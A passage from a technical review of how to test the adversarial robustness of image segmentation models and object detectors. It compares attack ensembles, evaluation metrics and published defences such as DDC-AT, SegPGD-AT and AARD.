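The more damaging attack for the first image is whichever one the second image gets. Attack B does more damage when the second image also gets B because the pedestrian class then already has so many false positives that classifying its ten true pixels correctly hardly raises the score.

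A tester could try every combination for two images, but three attacks on the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC give $3^{1449}$ combinations, or about $10^{691}$. Croce and colleagues use a greedy search instead:

1. Compute the pooled mIoU for each attack used on all images, and start from the attack with the lowest score.
2. Shuffle the images and go through them one by one. Switch an image to another attack if this lowers the pooled mIoU.
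3. Repeat the second step until a whole round brings no improvement, which usually takes 5 to 10 rounds.

The search needs only the true positives, false positives and false negatives for each class, image and attack. It never runs the model again, so it adds almost no computation. Because it changes one image at a time, it can miss a combination that lowers mIoU only when two images change together. A better search might find a slightly lower mIoU among the same attacked images.

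### Re-testing DDC-AT with SEA

Xu, Zhao and Jia published the first detailed study of adversarial training for segmentation in 2021. Their method, DDC-AT (dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training), adds branches to the network and trains on batches that are half clean and half attacked. Gu and colleagues broke it with SegPGD at a radius of 8/255. Croce and colleagues later attacked it at 2/255, along with their own models and an undefended one.

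| Model and radius | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, SegPGD | Accuracy, SEA | mIoU, SegPGD | mIoU, SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended UPerNet, PASCAL VOC, 1/255 | 93.4 | 12.9 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| DDC-AT PSPNet, PASCAL VOC, 2/255 | 92.8 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Their UPerNet, PASCAL VOC, 8/255 | 92.7 | 74.2 | 71.7 | 41.4 | 34.6 |
| Their UPerNet, PASCAL VOC, 12/255 | 92.7 | 45.3 | 28.1 | 15.8 | 5.5 |
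| Their UPerNet, ADE20K, 8/255 | 70.5 | 28.5 | 26.4 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Their Segmenter, ADE20K, 8/255 | 69.1 | 38.5 | 33.3 | 8.6 | 5.4 |

At a quarter of the usual radius, the DDC-AT model gets 3.9% of its pixels right under SegPGD and 0.2% under SEA. Either figure is low enough to show that the model isn't robust, though the paper presents the 3.9% as a false sign of robustness. SEA makes a bigger difference for models that do resist attack. On the PASCAL VOC UPerNet at 12/255, it lowers accuracy by 17 points more than SegPGD does, but over half of that gap comes from the weaker optimiser that Croce and colleagues used for SegPGD.

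### Training from a robust backbone

Much of the UPerNet's robustness comes from its initial weights. Segmentation models usually start from a backbone pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Croce and colleagues replaced this backbone with an adversarially trained one, which kept 49.5% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, where the ordinary version kept none. They initialized the rest of the network randomly, as usual, and then trained the whole model on images attacked at 4/255. The table gives its pixel accuracy on PASCAL VOC under SEA.

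| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 50.2 | 9.3 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 44.1 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 22.0 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 | 28.1 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8 | 88.6 | 71.5 | 23.7 |

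Training from an ordinary backbone with two attack steps for 50 epochs (passes through the training images) gave almost no robustness, although a similar amount of training is enough for an ImageNet classifier. Starting from the robust backbone fixed this without adding compute per epoch. With five steps, 50 epochs from the robust backbone did about as well as 300 from the ordinary one. On ADE20K, accuracy at 8/255 was 30.6% after 32 epochs from the robust backbone, compared with 24.6% after 128 epochs from the ordinary one.

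These savings matter because training with $k$ attack steps takes about $k+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. They don't account for the computation needed to train the robust classifier, but several such classifiers are publicly available.

Croce and colleagues could not run SEA on Gu and colleagues' SegPGD-AT model, which was trained on images attacked with SegPGD, because Gu's group had not released it. It therefore remained unclear which group's model was more robust. Croce's group quotes an mIoU of 17.0% on PASCAL VOC for the seven-step version of SegPGD-AT after a 100-step attack at 8/255. Their own PSPNet, trained from a robust ResNet-50, kept only 11.2% under SEA, but SEA is a much harder test.

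### Ten attacks on 28 models

Halmosi and colleagues got round this by training SegPGD-AT models themselves with Gu and colleagues' code. They tested 22 adversarially trained models and six undefended ones on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes at 8/255. Every model faced ten attacks:

- four losses from an earlier version of SEA;
- two attacks with projected Adam, one of which raises the cross-entropy and the other of which lowers the cosine similarity between the model's class scores and the correct labels;
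- ALMA prox and a related smallest-perturbation attack, PDPGD;
- Dense Adversary Generation with two step sizes.

The earlier SEA used the masked and Jensen–Shannon losses, a SegPGD-style loss and a "spherical" loss, which lowers the correct class's score after rescaling the scores to a fixed length. It lacked the class-balanced loss, so none of the ten attacks aimed specifically at mIoU. For both kinds of mIoU, the group kept the attack with the lowest mIoU on each image rather than running a greedy search. For both reasons, a tester using the published SEA might get lower pooled scores than the group did.

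The table shows some of the PASCAL VOC results in percent, without an attack and under all ten attacks. Pooled mIoU sums the counts over all images before computing the score, while image-wise mIoU averages the scores of the individual images.

| Model | Accuracy | Pooled mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, undefended | 91.9 → 0.0 | 68.9 → 0.0 | 70.7 → 0.0 |
| PSPNet, DDC-AT | 91.4 → 0.0 | 67.5 → 0.0 | 69.3 → 0.0 |
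| PSPNet, SegPGD-AT, half-clean batches | 88.2 → 0.2 | 51.6 → 0.0 | 55.8 → 0.1 |
| PSPNet, SegPGD-AT, attacked images only | 79.1 → 46.2 | 23.3 → 5.9 | 36.1 → 13.3 |
| UPerNet, SEA-AT-Tiny | 92.8 → 71.8 | 72.1 → 32.8 | 74.1 → 13.2 |
| UPerNet, SEA-AT-Small | 93.1 → 70.6 | 73.5 → 32.7 | 75.1 → 12.9 |

Halmosi and colleagues use the names SEA-AT-Tiny and SEA-AT-Small for two of Croce's UPerNets, which have backbones of different sizes. The names are slightly misleading because Croce's group trained both models with PGD and used SEA only to test them.

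None of the twelve models trained on half-clean batches kept more than 0.51% of its pixels correct under attack. In a separate search for the smallest perturbation, Halmosi and colleagues found that DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT resisted only changes below 0.5/255, compared with 0.25/255 for undefended models, a difference too small to matter in practice.

The evidence against SegPGD-AT is slightly weaker than the evidence against DDC-AT, because the group used published weights for DDC-AT but retrained SegPGD-AT themselves. Their retrained PSPNet had a clean mIoU of only 51.6%, whereas Gu and colleagues reported 74.5% for their seven-step version. Differences in image preparation probably explain some of this gap, since the DDC-AT model also scored about eight points lower in the group's test than in Croce and colleagues' test. They are unlikely to explain all of it, so the original SegPGD-AT model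 may have been better than the retrained one.

The two SegPGD-AT rows differ only in the content of the training batches. Training only on attacked images raised accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 46.2%, but the model performed much worse on clean images, with an mIoU of 23.3%. Halmosi and Jelasity had already concluded in 2023 that a model needs to train on attacked images alone to gain any robustness, and that it loses accuracy as a result.

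Croce's experiments show that training only on attacked images is not enough. A UPerNet with an ordinary backbone, trained this way for 50 epochs with two attack steps, still failed. The five-step models show that clean accuracy doesn't have to fall, at least with a newer architecture and a good starting point.

### What the extra attacks contribute

Testing with a single weak attack can make a network seem much more robust than it is. A DeepLabV3 network trained with DDC-AT on Cityscapes had an image-wise mIoU of 49.6% without an attack. Dense Adversary Generation with the smaller step size reduced this only to 45.3%, but all ten attacks together reduced it to 0.02%. The same weak attack had reduced an undefended DeepLabV3 to 5.5%, so a tester who relied on it would have concluded that DDC-AT made the network about eight times as robust.

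This is an extreme case, because seven of the ten attacks each brought the DDC-AT network below 3% alone. The ensemble improves less on the best single attack when the model has some real robustness. For the DeepLabV3 trained with SegPGD-AT on attacked images only, the best single attack reduced image-wise mIoU to 23.1%, and all ten combined reduced it to 21.8%.

A tester still needs a diverse set of attacks, because they can't know in advance which will work best. Halmosi and colleagues recorded which attack lowered each image's mIoU the most. For the PSPNet trained only on SegPGD-attacked images, it was projected Adam with cross-entropy on 67% of the Cityscapes images. For SEA-AT-Small, the same attack was the most damaging on just 8% of the PASCAL VOC images, while the Jensen–Shannon loss was the most damaging on 42%, more than any other.

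The group concludes that every attack contributes something, but some contribute very little. In the twelve cases they plot in the main paper, PDPGD and the two versions of Dense Adversary Generation each won on at most 1% of the images. A tester with limited computing time could drop these three and use the time for a loss aimed at mIoU.

### Pooled and image-wise mIoU

The two re-tests agree closely on pixel accuracy. At 8/255, Croce and colleagues measured 71.7% for the smaller UPerNet and 71.0% for the larger one, while the ten attacks left 71.8% and 70.6%. The match is partly luck, because Croce's group attacked a central crop of each image and Halmosi's group attacked the whole image. Still, seven more attacks revealed no large weakness that SEA had missed. The image-wise scores are lower because they measure the damage differently.

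With $K$ classes and $I$ images, and with $TP_{si}$, $FP_{si}$ and $FN_{si}$ as the counts for class $s$ in image $i$, the two scores are

$$\text{pooled} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_s \frac{\sum_i TP_{si}}{\sum_i \left(TP_{si}+FP_{si}+FN_{si}\right)}, \qquad \text{image-wise} = \frac{1}{IK}\sum_i\sum_s \frac{TP_{si}}{TP_{si}+FP_{si}+FN_{si}}.$$

Image-wise IoU can show the loss of a small object more clearly than pooled IoU or pixel accuracy. Suppose a test set has two images with one bird each, one covering 10,000 pixels and the other 100. After an attack, the model labels 9,000 pixels of the large bird correctly and none of the small bird's, with no false positives. The pooled IoU for birds is 9,000/10,100, or 0.89, while the image-wise IoU is the average of 0.9 and 0, or 0.45. If each image has 512 by 512 pixels and the background stays correct, pixel accuracy is 99.8%.

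Halmosi and colleagues suggest that Croce's UPerNets are more robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. Without an attack, SEA-AT-Small has a pooled mIoU of 73.5% and an image-wise mIoU of 75.1%. Under attack, these fall to 32.7% and 12.9%. The PSPNet trained on SegPGD-attacked images has a similar image-wise score under attack, 13.3%, but a pooled score of only 5.9%. In two example photographs of birds, the attacks erase the small birds completely but leave more of the large one.

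Their explanation is plausible, but the gap between the scores doesn't prove it, because a few stray pixels can also lower image-wise mIoU sharply. The formula does not define the IoU of a class that appears neither in the image nor in the prediction. A common solution is to leave such classes out of that image's average, and the high clean scores suggest that the group did so. If a large bird keeps an IoU of 0.9 under attack and the background 0.95, the image scores 92.5%. But if the attack also turns a handful of pixels into each of six classes absent from the image, those classes enter the average with an IoU of 0. The image's score then drops to about 23%, even though the bird is nearly intact and the pooled score would barely change.

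Neither group reports a direct test, which would sort the objects by size and measure what share of each object's pixels the model still classifies correctly under attack. Without one, image-wise mIoU is useful for showing that predictions for many individual images are badly damaged, but it doesn't measure how much of the damage falls on small objects.

### Background pixels

In PASCAL VOC, 74% of the validation pixels belong to the background class. A program that ignored the image and labelled every pixel as background would therefore have an accuracy of 74%, and no attack could lower it. This is slightly higher than the accuracy of either UPerNet under attack. An accuracy of about 70% therefore means little on this dataset, although the UPerNets are clearly more useful than such a program, which would have a pooled mIoU of under 4%.

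Halmosi and colleagues also computed every score without the pixels whose true label is background. Under attack, SEA-AT-Small still labels 55.5% of the remaining pixels correctly. The accuracy of the PSPNet trained on SegPGD-attacked images falls from 46.2% with background pixels to 9.1% without them, so most of its apparent robustness came from the background.

SEA-AT-Small has 70.6% overall accuracy and 12.9% image-wise mIoU when background pixels are included, and 55.5% and 7.5% when they are excluded. Comparing the 70.6% accuracy with the 7.5% mIoU would be misleading, because only the accuracy figure includes the background.

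The 7.5% is also less alarming than it looks, because the model scores only 43.5% on this measure without an attack. That is oddly low for a model that labels 88.5% of object pixels correctly. According to the paper, the background's IoU doesn't count here, but the scores would fit a calculation that includes it in the average as 0 whenever the model labels an object pixel as background. This would roughly halve the score of an image with one object. The attack leaves about 17% of the clean image-wise mIoU with or without the background, so the main finding does not depend on this detail.

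Leaving out the background hides false alarms. If an attack makes the model predict a pedestrian where there is only background, the score ignores those pixels. The pooled mIoU of SEA-AT-Small under attack is therefore higher without background pixels (43.8%) than with them (32.7%). A tester should attack all pixels and report scores with and without the background.

### Checking for gradient masking

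All three SEA attacks follow the model's gradients, so they can fail together if a defence masks those gradients. The simplest check for this is to increase the radius. At 128/255, an attacker could turn every image into the same flat grey, so no model could tell them apart. If a model under attack still scores better than it would by giving every image the same answer, the attack has missed perturbations that must exist. In practice, accuracy should approach zero at a much smaller radius. On the PASCAL VOC UPerNet, it fell from 88.6% to 71.7% and then 28.1% as the radius grew from 4/255 to 12/255, with no sign of levelling off.

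Another check is a transfer attack, in which the tester computes the perturbation on a different model and applies it to the defended one. This requires no gradients from the defended model. A transferred perturbation should do less damage than one computed on the defended model itself. If it does more, the defended model's gradients are probably misleading. Croce and colleagues ran this check on their ADE20K Segmenter, which has an accuracy of 69.1% without an attack.

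| Source of the perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Segmenter | 68.8% | 68.6% | 68.3% |
| Segmenter with ordinary adversarial training | 66.3% | 63.1% | 57.4% |
| The model itself (SEA) | 55.3% | 33.3% | 8.9% |

The model passes, but perturbations from the undefended network had so little effect that they hardly test it. Perturbations from the adversarially trained network are more informative because they transferred to some extent.

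The tester can also run a black-box attack, which queries the model for its outputs without using gradients. AutoAttack, the standard ensemble for classifiers, includes one called Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that bring the attack closer to success. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each part of AutoAttack contributes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three adversarially trained classifiers at 8/255, adding Square Attack and the one other remaining attack to the APGD attacks raised the success rate by at most 0.2 points. On a fourth classifier, whose defence relies on obscuring its gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

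SEA does not include a black-box attack. Croce and colleagues say that developing an efficient one for segmentation models is a separate research problem, and they acknowledge that SEA may overestimate robustness where a defence masks its gradients. The number of queries required is probably part of the difficulty. For one of the robust classifiers that Melis and colleagues tested, Square Attack alone took about 3,400 queries per image. In segmentation, changing one square affects only the predictions for pixels whose receptive fields include it, so an attacker has to find useful changes all over the image.

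Croce's group argues that gradient masking is typically not a problem for adversarially trained models. The results for the three robust classifiers support this, but DDC-AT is a counterexample if Halmosi and Jelasity are right that the published DDC-AT models, though adversarially trained, only obscure their gradients. Adversarial training alone is therefore not a good reason to skip the checks for masking.

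### Adaptive tests

A fixed ensemble attacks every model in the same way, which makes scores comparable. An adaptive test starts from the particular defence and looks for an attack that gets around it. Halmosi and Jelasity did this for DDC-AT by attacking the network's internal features as well as its output:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,L\big(f(X+\delta),\,y\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(b(X+\delta),\,z\big).$$

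Here $L$ is the cross-entropy averaged over pixels, $b(X+\delta)$ is the output of the backbone and $z$ is a random vector. The second term pushes the features in an arbitrary direction, away from those the rest of the network can use. This gives the attack a gradient even where the output layer provides little. They describe this attack as crucial in exposing the weakness of the DDC-AT models, and on some networks it did far more damage than PGD. SEA later broke the DDC-AT models without targeting the internal features, so better losses and a better optimiser would have been enough for these models.

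Some other defences remove noise from the image with an autoencoder or a filter before an ordinary model segments it. Croce and colleagues point out that researchers have tested such defences for segmentation only with short attacks, and that stronger tests broke similar defences for classifiers. An adaptive attacker treats the filter and the model as one function and computes the gradient through both. If the filter has no useful gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws so that the perturbation works on most of them.

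A detector, which tries to recognise attacked images and reject them, calls for an extra term in the loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_a L\big(f(X+\delta)_a,\,y_a\big) - \lambda\, D(X+\delta),$$

where $D$ is the detector's alarm score and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed. Halmosi and colleagues make this point about detectors that compare the outputs of several tasks or several models: one perturbation can mislead all of them at once. The tester should then count an attack as successful only if it corrupts the segmentation and the detector raises no alarm. SEA ignores the detector entirely, so a high detection rate on SEA's images doesn't show that the detector would catch an attacker who knows about it.

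## Testing object detectors

An object detector returns a list of boxes that can grow or shrink under attack, whereas a segmentation model always returns one label per pixel. A tester therefore needs a score that counts both missed objects and false detections. The detector also discards most of its predictions before returning the list, so the tester has to attack predictions that never appear in the output.

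### From candidate boxes to mAP

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, describe a detector's raw output as a large set of candidates of the form

$$\hat{o}_i = (b_i^x,\ b_i^y,\ b_i^w,\ b_i^h,\ C_i,\ p_i).$$

The first four numbers give the centre, width and height of the box. The objectness $C_i$ is the probability that the box contains any object at all, and $p_i$ holds the class probabilities. From there to a score takes four steps:

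1. The detector drops candidates whose confidence is below a threshold.
2. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) takes the most confident remaining box of a class, deletes the others of that class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the next most confident box.
3. The tester compares the surviving boxes with the true objects. A box is correct if it has the right class and an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with an object that no other box has claimed.
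4. The tester computes average precision for each class and averages over classes.

The IoU of two boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted box is the right size but is shifted sideways by a third of its width, its IoU with the true box is exactly 0.5.

To compute average precision (AP), the tester ranks all predicted boxes of one class, from the whole test set, by confidence. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. AP is the mean precision at equally spaced levels of recall, using for each level the best precision available at that recall or higher. The mean AP over classes is the mAP. Some benchmarks also average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. AP50 is the score at 0.5 alone.

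Suppose a test set contains ten cars, and the detector finds nine of them with a confidence of at least 0.6 and the tenth with 0.25. With finely spaced recall levels, AP changes as follows:

| Effect of the attack | AP for cars |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 100 false boxes with confidence 0.1 | 100% |
| 10 false boxes with confidence 0.3 | 95% |
| One car missed | 90% |
| 10 false boxes with confidence 0.99 | 50% |

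The hundred faint boxes have no effect on average precision because they rank below every car. The ten boxes at 0.3 rank above only the tenth car, so precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and 10/20 after that. Missing a car lowers average precision by ten points because recall never gets past 0.9. False boxes lower average precision substantially only when they have high confidence scores.

AP depends on the order of the confidences, not their size. An attack that halved every confidence would leave AP unchanged, provided the tester keeps even the lowest-confidence boxes. But a deployed detector that ignores boxes below 0.5 would then report almost nothing. A tester who knows a system's confidence threshold should therefore also count missed objects and false boxes at that threshold.

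### Why an attack on one box fails

Suppose three candidate boxes cover the same pedestrian, with confidences of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.81, and overlap enough for NMS to keep only the first. If an attacker who sees only that box lowers its confidence to 0.05, NMS keeps the 0.88 box instead, which is nearly the same, and the detector still finds the pedestrian. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) names this replacement as one of the two main obstacles to attacking detectors, along with the number of candidates.

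This problem can be avoided by attacking the candidates before NMS removes any of them. The joint attack is the same as for segmentation, except that it sums over candidates instead of pixels. If the perturbation pushes all three boxes below the threshold, there is no box left for NMS to output.

Attacking a fixed set of regions isn't quite enough against a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN. Its first stage, the region proposal network, also runs on the altered image and can propose new regions that the attack didn't cover. Xie and colleagues found that the second stage may classify these correctly. An attacker can't cover every possible box, because an image of 1000 by 600 pixels contains about 90 billion.

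They solved this by making the candidates dense. The proposal network runs its own NMS, which normally deletes a region if its IoU with a better one exceeds 0.70. Raising this limit to 0.90 increased the average number of regions per image about tenfold. From these they kept every region that met two conditions:

- its IoU with the closest true object was above 0.1;
- the network gave that object's class a probability above 0.1.

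Both limits are low, so the attack includes many poor boxes that could become the best remaining ones. Almost any plausible box then lies within a few pixels of one the attack has corrupted, and neighbouring boxes tend to share the error. Xie and colleagues report that the attack did more damage when it included more regions. Their method requires access to the proposal network, so it doesn't apply directly to one-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD, which predict boxes and classes in a single pass.

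Attacks can also target NMS. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called Daedalus that shrinks the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap, so that NMS keeps them all. A related attack is meant to delay the detector's output by producing so many boxes that NMS slows down, and mAP doesn't measure this delay.

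### Choosing what to corrupt

Detectors are trained on the sum of three losses, for objectness, box coordinates and class. An attacker can increase all three or just one. Chow and colleagues built a family of attacks, called TOG, from these choices. All take signed gradient steps within a fixed radius, as PGD does.

| TOG attack | What each step does | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Raises all three losses for the true objects | Fall in mAP |
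| Vanishing | Lowers the objectness loss for an empty scene | Share of previously detected objects that no box covers |
| Fabrication | Raises the objectness loss for an empty scene | Share of images with more boxes than before |
| Mislabelling | Lowers the full loss for the same boxes with chosen wrong labels | Share of previously detected objects that take the chosen label |

Vanishing and fabrication use the same loss in opposite directions. If the objectness loss is a binary cross-entropy, its value for an empty scene is

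$$L_{\mathrm{obj}}(X+\delta, \emptyset) = -\sum_i \log(1-C_i).$$

When $C_i$ comes from a sigmoid, the derivative of this loss with respect to the sigmoid's input is $C_i$, so a candidate at 0.9 gets nine times the weight of one at 0.1. This weighting suits the vanishing attack because it concentrates the gradient on the boxes that still have the highest confidence, then shifts it to others as their confidence falls. It is less suitable for fabrication, since most of the gradient goes to boxes that the detector already scores highly. Plain cross-entropy puts too much weight on pixels that are already wrong for much the same reason. A loss that favoured candidates just below the threshold might produce more false boxes.

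On PASCAL VOC, ten steps of the untargeted attack at about 8/255 cut the mAP of a YOLOv3 detector from 83.4% to 0.6%. On Faster R-CNN, which scored 67.4% without an attack, Chow and colleagues compared it with three older methods:

| Attack | mAP left | Largest change to a colour value | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOG, untargeted | 2.6% | 0.031 | 1.7 |
| Dense Adversary Generation | 3.6% | 0.024 | 8.0 |
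| RAP | 4.8% | 0.082 | 4.0 |
| UEA | 18.1% | 0.343 | 0.2 |

RAP attacks the proposal network's objectness and box coordinates, while UEA trains a separate network to generate perturbations. The table shows that TOG is fast, but not which attack is strongest, because each attack changed the image by a different amount. Dense Adversary Generation, for example, came within a point of TOG with a smaller maximum change to the image.

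Attacking only the box coordinates usually does much less damage than attacking the classification. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) attacked an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN on MS-COCO, a large dataset of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, raising the classification loss reduced AP50 to 25.5%, while raising the coordinate loss reduced it to 40.5%. A box can shift by up to a third of its width and still count as correct under AP50, so a coordinate attack can move a box noticeably without lowering the score. At a stricter IoU threshold of 0.75, the scores were 15.1% and 17.0%. The gap also narrowed on two other detectors, to 8 and 12 points. Testers who need precise positions, for instance to estimate distance, should therefore include a coordinate attack and a stricter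 threshold.

Attack results also depend on the implementation. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote TOG for another software library and ran the untargeted version for ten steps with a radius of 10/255. The attack left YOLOv3 with an mAP of about 21% on MS-COCO. Chow and colleagues had reported 3.5% for the same type of detector on the same dataset, using the same number of steps and a smaller radius. The trained weights differed, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that their versions may not reproduce the original results. Still, a tester who used the weaker version would have concluded that this undefended detector was fairly robust.

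In the rewritten version, the vanishing attack lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 52.8% to 32.1%, and the fabrication attack lowered it to 38.3%. This difference is weak evidence of which attack is more dangerous, because fabrication can fill the output with false boxes while lowering mAP only moderately, as in the example with the cars.

### Detectors without non-maximum suppression

DETR, a transformer-based detector, doesn't need NMS. It predicts a fixed number of boxes, and during training an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one of them. The network learns to label the unpaired boxes "no object". This teaches it to avoid duplicates, so no later step has to delete them.

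Attacks that exploit a proposal network or NMS don't apply to these detectors. When an attack suppresses a detection, there is no stack of near-identical boxes to replace it, although another prediction may still take over the object. An attack can also aim to create duplicates, since nothing removes a second box on the same car and the tester counts it as a false positive. The loss depends on which prediction is paired with which object, and this pairing may change between two steps. The attack then targets a different set of predictions from the one it has been corrupting. Recomputing the pairing at every step, or attacking all predictions at once, should avoid most of this problem.

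DETR's design doesn't make it robust. Li and colleagues attacked DN-DETR, a variant that trains faster, using a 20-step attack on its classification loss that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Without a defence, DN-DETR's AP50 fell from 61.9% to 0.2%, close to the 0.1% that Faster R-CNN scored under attack.

### Re-testing earlier defences

Li and colleagues ran these attacks to re-evaluate published defences. Earlier papers had tested their detectors with FGSM or with PGD whose step size equalled the radius ε. With such a large step, a colour value that starts unchanged can only end up shifted by −ε, 0 or +ε. Li and colleagues used a step of ε/4, which allows nine possible shifts, and ran 20 steps with ε = 8/255 on PASCAL VOC. This step size did the most damage of the four they tried. They ran three attacks on every detector: one on the classification loss, one on the coordinate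 loss and one on both, with weights that compensate for class imbalance.

They didn't use AutoAttack because it is slow on detectors and some of its parts only make sense for a single label.

The defences were three forms of adversarial training. MTD attacks the larger of the classification and coordinate losses for each object, CWAT balances the classes, and AARD adds a discriminator that distinguishes clean images from attacked ones and adjusts the network accordingly. As a baseline, Li and colleagues trained detectors on attacks against the ordinary detection loss. The table gives AP50 in percent.

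| Training | SSD, no attack | SSD, classification attack | Faster R-CNN, no attack | Faster R-CNN, classification attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.2 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | – | – |
| Ordinary loss | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Ordinary loss, robust backbone | 58.2 | 25.2 | 69.7 | 32.2 |

AARD's original paper reported 41.5% under the classification attack. The re-test used the published code and weights at the same radius and changed only the step size, and the score fell to 0.7%, below that of the undefended detector. Li and colleagues found that the discriminator recognised only large perturbations, so it missed a series of small steps. MTD and CWAT provide some robustness, but no more than the ordinary loss does, so their special losses seem to add no protection against a better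 attack.

The same team found a similar weakness in earlier work on panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects. The earlier attack lowered an undefended model's quality score to 12.3%, while the team's attack lowered it to 1.5%.

This re-evaluation is much more convincing as evidence against AARD than as a measure of how robust the other detectors are. It runs attacks for twenty steps, which is few by the standards of segmentation, where longer attacks did far more damage to defended networks. It also scores the three attacks separately instead of keeping the worst result for each image. A stronger test could well lower the 32.2%.

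### The effect of the backbone

The last row of the table differs from the one above it mainly in the initial weights. Li and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 backbone that had been adversarially trained to classify ImageNet photographs, then trained the whole detector on attacked images. On Faster R-CNN, this raised AP50 under attack by 13 points and clean AP50 by 11. Croce and colleagues found a similar benefit for segmentation.

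A detector that starts from a robust backbone can easily lose that robustness if the backbone learns too fast. With the AdamW optimiser, AP50 under attack was only 21.2% when the backbone learned at the same rate as the rest of the detector, 32.2% when it learned at a tenth of that rate, and 30.0% when it was frozen. Ten times as much adversarial training from an ordinary backbone levelled off well below the result with a robust one. A method that reuses each gradient for both the attack and the weight update matched full PGD training, which took 20 times as long.

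Li and colleagues then asked whether the backbone matters more than the parts specific to detection. They trained three very different detectors on MS-COCO, each with two robust backbones, and attacked the classification loss at 4/255. Each cell gives AP50 in percent, first without an attack and then under attack.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (two stages) | 49.3 → 25.5 | 55.4 → 32.4 |
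| FCOS (one stage) | 46.6 → 25.2 | 53.8 → 31.7 |
| DN-DETR (transformer) | 49.1 → 27.7 | 52.0 → 32.0 |

Changing the backbone shifts the score under attack by 4 to 7 points, compared with at most 2.5 for changing the detector. Some of the gain from ConvNeXt-T reflects better detection in general, because it also scores higher on clean images. The share of clean AP50 kept under attack rises more modestly, from 52–56% to 58–62%.

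MS-COCO also reports scores by object size, so it measures performance on small objects more directly than the segmentation re-tests did. With the ResNet-50 backbone, the three detectors kept 54% to 55% of their AP (averaged over the ten IoU thresholds) on large objects but only 37% to 42% on small ones. Most errors were missed objects and boxes drawn around background.

### White-box and black-box rankings

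A perturbation made using another model may still fool a detector that resists attacks through its own gradients. Nguyen and colleagues tested seven undefended detectors against both kinds of attack on 500 MS-COCO images. They used a method called EBAD, with a perturbation size of 10/255 and up to ten steps. The table shows the relative drop in mAP.

| Detector | Perturbation from the same detector | Average over perturbations from the other six |
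|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, MobileNet backbone | 43.4% | 4.4% |
| RetinaNet | 27.4% | 11.1% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 backbone | 22.8% | 5.1% |
| FCOS | 18.3% | 6.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| GLIP | 14.9% | 4.6% |
| DETR | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not correlated, and they describe DETR and GLIP (a detector pretrained on images and text) as relatively robust. The black-box column shows only that these transferred perturbations did little harm to any of the seven detectors. The white-box column is much less reliable, because EBAD was designed for transfer and its objective is to change labels, not to lower mAP. On Faster R-CNN with the full validation set, it did more damage with one step than with ten.

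Perturbations computed on RetinaNet lowered DETR's mAP by 8.8%, more than perturbations computed on DETR itself did. As in the transfer check for gradient masking, this suggests that EBAD failed to find the perturbations that break DETR. This explanation is even more likely because the undefended DN-DETR collapsed at less than half the radius.

Studies disagree about which other detector makes the best source of perturbations. Li and colleagues found that perturbations transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone. In Chow and colleagues' tests, however, perturbations from Faster R-CNN barely affected an SSD detector with the same type of backbone, lowering its mAP from 76.1% to 75.8%. Li's detectors were adversarially trained from the same robust weights with a slow-learning backbone, so their internal features probably stayed much more similar. A tester of an undefended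 detector can't rely on a shared architecture to make perturbations transfer and should try several sources.

An attacker without gradients or a suitable substitute model can query the detector and observe how its output changes. This is harder than querying a classifier, because the detector returns only the boxes that survive NMS and the top score of each. Liang and colleagues designed their attack, PRFA, for this setting. It perturbs random rectangles in areas likely to contain objects and keeps a change if the predicted boxes overlap the true ones less or their confidence falls. It tries many rectangles in parallel at first and fewer later. Perturbing a whole region also affects the boxes that would otherwise replace a suppressed one.

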